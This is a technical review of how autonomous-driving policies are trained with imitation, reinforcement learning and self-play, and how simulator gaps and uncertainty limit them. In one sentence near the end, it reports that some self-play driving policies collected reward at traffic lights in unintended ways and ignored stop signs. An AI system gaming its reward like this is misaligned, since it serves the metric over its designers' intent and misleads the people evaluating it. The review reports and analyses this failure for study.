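In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based policy first to perceive its surroundings and then to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving. They then alternated imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the policy practised in reconstructions of recorded scenes. They built the reconstructions by 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, translucent blobs to the camera images so that software can draw the scene from positions where the camera never was. They reconstructed 4,305 scenes of dense, risky traffic and kept 337 of them for testing.

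The reward penalises hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path and pointing too far from the driver's heading. Any of these ends the run. Because collisions are rare, this reward alone gives little guidance, so the training adds objectives that favour particular corrections. After a collision with something ahead, for example, they raise the probability of all the slower actions. Without these objectives, the collision ratio was 0.249, no better than imitation.

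| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 0.125 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 |

The best mixture had less than half as many collisions as imitation alone, and it stayed about a quarter closer to the human path than reinforcement learning alone. The evidence that four steps are better than eight is weaker, since the difference is about 12 collisions across 337 scenes.

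RAD's reward does not penalize uncertainty, and it would penalize a policy for taking the side road to avoid the roadworks if the human driver had gone straight through. The policy would soon exceed the permitted distance from the driver's path, which would end the run with a penalty. The policy can learn to brake or steer around a hazard, but only while staying close to that path.

DriveMLP, whose large gain over cloning came from training in a simulator, has the same restriction. Canevaro and colleagues end the run with a fixed penalty if the car collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the human driver's path. The position part of the reward is:

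exp(−α δ / κ)

Here δ is the car's distance from the human driver's position, κ is the distance the driver travelled in that step, and α sets how quickly the reward falls. If the driver was going twice as fast, the car can be twice as far away for the same reward. The surrounding traffic has to replay its recorded movements, because if it reacted to the car, the human path might no longer be sensible to follow.

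Canevaro and colleagues also trained the same network with a version of Waymo's combination of cloning and reinforcement learning. It scored 78.05 on the reactive nuPlan test, far above plain cloning but about eight points below DriveMLP. They reasonably describe their own method as imitation that uses reinforcement learning only as an optimisation tool, so the result is evidence of more reliable copying, not of avoidance.

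### Self-play with little or no human driving

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without any human driving data, using Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Copies of the policy controlled all the simulated road users, up to 150 on each map. Together they drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

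The reward covers reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane. It also penalises running red lights and stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. The reward weights vary randomly between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each copy of the policy observes its own reward weights but not those of its neighbours, and has to cope with whatever they do.

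One of their tests closely resembles the roadworks example. They placed an obstruction on the car's usual route, 156 metres ahead, and the policy took another route to its goal. The value function also gave lower estimates along the road leading to the obstruction. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance, so the test shows a learned policy changing its route well beyond the four-second horizon of robust imitative planning. However, the policy could observe the obstruction from the start, and the obstruction would have stopped it reaching its goal, whereas an unfamiliar but open road would not have lowered its reward.

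In a long simulated test, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. This figure is not comparable with the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because the test used the policy's own simulator with less noise than in training, and every simulated road user had settings that put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caution that they worked entirely in simulation, and they suggest adding imitation to help the policy transfer to real roads.

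Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving such a policy needs. They first cloned a policy τ from a small set of recordings and froze it. They then trained a new policy π by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. A second term penalised it for departing from the clone:

L(π) = L_RL(π) + β E[D(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o))]

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The average is taken over observations o from the new policy's own driving, whereas BC-SAC's cloning term uses only recorded states.

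In tests among replayed human traffic, the policy caused collisions in 2.1% of runs without the clone and 0.7% with a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of runs. Thirty minutes was apparently enough to teach conventions such as waiting for others to pass. But the car left the road in 1.4% of runs with the clone, up from 0.6% without it. A clone trained on so little data may give poor guidance in many of the situations where the new policy uses it. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving to supply a reward for human-like behaviour during self-play.

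### Copying a policy that learnt by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning from camera images is slow because a large vision network has to run at each of billions of steps. Two recent systems therefore train a small teacher that receives the positions of all road users directly, and then train a camera-based student to copy it.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* first trains a teacher by reinforcement learning, much as Gigaflow trains its policy, with a reward based on factors such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. A student then drives every car in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. The teacher supplies the correct path in each state the student reaches, as an expert would in DAgger. Finally, engineers retrain only the part of the student that perceives the scene, so that it works with real images.

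On HUGSIM, which tests camera-based planners in reconstructions of real streets, the student scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 when the same planner copied human driving. A simpler planner that outputs a single path scored 33.2 as the student and 20.7 when it copied human driving. These gains also come from a reward that does not penalize uncertainty.

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a teacher called DriveRL, which practised in 922,703 scenes from nuPlan's recordings. The recordings supplied the starting positions, the goals and the movements of some road users, but the teacher never copied the human driver. Its reward at each step is:

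r = h + (1 − d)(g + (1/110) Πₖ qₖ)

The penalty for a serious safety event is h, and d is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise. The bonus for reaching the goal is g. The six scores qₖ lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, compliance with rules and comfort, but none of them measures uncertainty. The formula multiplies the scores, so five good ones cannot make up for a bad one.

DriveRL averaged 93.01 across six nuPlan tests, or 93.57 with a search at driving time, while replaying the human driver's recorded path averaged 83.1. Part of that gap is unfair to the human, because in half of the tests the traffic reacts to the car but the replayed driver cannot react to the traffic. In the other half, where all the traffic replays its recorded movements, DriveRL with search averaged 94.2 and the human replay averaged 91.2.

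The search works like a short planner with a value function at the end. It takes the policy's preferred action and 63 sampled alternatives, simulates each for one second, and adds the value function's estimate of the reward after that. An alternative replaces the preferred action only if it scores better by a fixed margin. The margin guards against small errors, but the search could still choose a bad action if the value function greatly overestimates an unfamiliar state. Rejecting actions on which an ensemble disagrees, as Hoel and colleagues do, could reduce that risk.

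DriveZero's camera-based student reached 95.3 on NAVSIM, which scores short plans made from recorded images. The human drivers scored 94.8. A separate experiment with a smaller network shows where the advantage came from:

| Paths the student copied | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human driver's | 93.92 |
| DriveRL's, towards the recorded goal | 93.61 |
| DriveRL's, towards several different goals | 94.41 |

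The teacher's paths helped because engineers can have the teacher drive where the human did not go, not because they were better than human paths for this purpose. At the junction, such a teacher could supply as many examples of route B as of route A, which the recordings cannot do, but nothing would lead it to choose B over A. The student would also be copying an expert that can see what is hidden behind vans, which the student cannot.

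### Letting uncertainty set the balance

BC-SAC and RAD mix imitation and reinforcement learning in the same proportion in every state. Engineers can instead adjust the weight on imitation according to the uncertainty in each state, but whether higher uncertainty should raise or lower that weight depends on the teacher.

An expert program that has access to the full state is still reliable in situations where the learner is uncertain, so the learner should copy the expert more in those situations. Haklidir's highway policy and Abouelazm and colleagues' expert takeovers both applied this idea, but neither showed a clear benefit from it.

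A cloned teacher is least reliable outside its own data, so the learner should copy it less there. One possible rule is:

β(s) = β₀ / (1 + u(s)/c)

With this rule, copying has its full weight β₀ where the clone's uncertainty u is zero, and a quarter of that weight where u is three times the constant c. On the tram track, the lower weight would let the policy learn the slow crossing that no driver recorded. Such a rule might also reduce the road departures that Cornelisse and colleagues observed with a 30-minute clone, although they did not test this kind of rule.

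Neither version would change the choice of route, because uncertainty is still low at the junction and the policy would copy the drivers' preference for A at almost full weight. Only an uncertainty penalty in the reward could change the route.

### What developers report from the road

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls large-scale closed-loop simulation essential for reinforcement learning, because simulated traffic has to respond when the car brakes or swerves. The paper also describes two safeguards around the learned policy in Waymo's driverless service. On the road, a separate AI system checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Another system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in millions of road miles each week and in simulated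 drives, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

The onboard check resembles the path checks that some research planners use. It reacts to what is wrong with a path, so it could approve an unfamiliar road with no visible hazard. Waymo's cars also carry detailed maps, which the company values in poor visibility and on complex roads. Maps could also help with avoidance by marking the tram track and the uncertainty that cars measured there on earlier trips. A route planner could then add a penalty for that uncertainty to route A without new training.

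Xiaomi has deployed DriveRL on a small fleet of cars. To do this, engineers trained it with self-play and added the errors of real perception systems to its inputs. It drove on a crowded city road in a demonstration. This shows that a policy trained without human demonstrations can control a real car in dense traffic, but it gives little evidence about how often the policy fails or how it behaves in unfamiliar places.

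### What the simulator leaves out

Practice in a simulator makes a driving policy familiar with the situations the simulator includes. However, the uncertain situations that matter most on the road are the ones the simulator omits, and the policy cannot learn to handle or avoid these by practicing there.

As training in a simulator reduces failures in the situations it includes, the situations it lacks account for a larger share of the failures that remain. Suppose that one drive in 1,000 includes a situation missing from the simulator, and that the policy fails in 20% of those drives and 1% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 1.02%, and the missing situations account for only 2% of the failures. If more training cuts the 1% to 0.01% but leaves the 20% unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.03%, and the missing situations account for two-thirds of the failures.

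A missing situation can be an ordinary one. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) built BehaviorBench, a benchmark that tests the same policy among different kinds of traffic. They selected 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction and trained a policy by self-play, rewarding it for reaching the goal and penalizing it for colliding or leaving the road. The table gives the policy's score out of 100.

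| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | With rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Simple rule-based drivers | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| Model trained on human driving | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 40.1 | 39.1 |

The policy almost never caused a collision when it drove among copies of itself. It caused about ten times as many among rule-based drivers, which do little more than follow their lane and keep their distance. More training did not close the gap, even after 100 billion steps, and a more detailed reward widened it. The policy also scored low among replayed drivers, and their inability to react may explain part of that. This explanation fits the rule-based drivers less well, because they do react to the car ahead.

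*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports similar trouble with policies intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, ignored stop signs and collected reward at traffic lights in unintended ways. An ensemble trained in the same simulator might not detect the overreliance on cooperation, because its members would all have learnt that other cars give way. Lütjens and colleagues' ensemble had the same limitation.

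BehaviorBench reports that a rule-based planner that follows lanes and checks for collisions scored 92.1 on nuPlan's most widely used test, but only 24.1 on the interactive scenes with rule-based traffic. A high nuPlan average is therefore weak evidence that a planner can handle unfamiliar situations. DriveRL's results on nuPlan's harder selection are more informative, because it scored 89.2 there in reactive traffic, while the same kind of rule-based planner scored 75.2.

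One response is to vary the simulation. Gigaflow's random reward weights create many driving styles, which Distelzweig and colleagues consider an effective but resource-intensive solution to the problem they found. *TerraZero* (2026) trains by self-play in program-generated worlds and scored higher than Gigaflow on nuPlan. Variation widens the range of situations the policy can handle, as UncArms' gains on new datasets also suggest. But a program varies only what its designers thought of, and randomizing driving styles does not add hazards such as flooded roads.

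Distelzweig and colleagues propose a remedy that takes fewer resources. Their hybrid planner uses the rule-based planner for routine driving and switches to the self-play policy only when every rule-based path would crash, leave the road or make no progress. The last column of the table shows the improvement. The hybrid still performed best when copies of the self-play policy drove the other cars, and it performed no better than the policy alone among cautious drivers.

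Reconstructed scenes include details that nobody had to think of adding, such as the actual layout of a tram track, but they become unreliable as the car leaves the recorded path. RAD ends a run after a large deviation partly because the images become noisy there. For the same reason, the policy cannot practise on the side road unless a recording also covers that road. Gao, Chen and colleagues also mention poor rendering of pedestrians and low light, and the other road users in their simulation do not react to the car.

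Fine-tuning on real failures starts with situations the simulator got wrong. The Waymo Critic finds such cases in a fleet's driving, and engineers could reconstruct each one and let the policy practise variations of it. A single failure can then improve every car's driving. But one car has to get into trouble first, and the policy usually learns to handle that situation better rather than to avoid the next unfamiliar one.

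Engineers could also use the simulator to teach the policy to avoid unfamiliar situations. They would leave some kinds of situation, such as tram tracks and roadworks, out of the ensemble's training data but keep them in the simulator, so that the ensemble stayed uncertain about them. A penalty for uncertainty would then teach the policy to turn off early when a sign or map indicated that one might be ahead. Engineers could vary which situations they withheld to teach the policy to respond to cues of unfamiliarity in general. To test this, they could withhold another kind of situation from both the ensemble and the policy, then count how often the car enters it when a familiar route is available. None of the systems described here has been tested this way.
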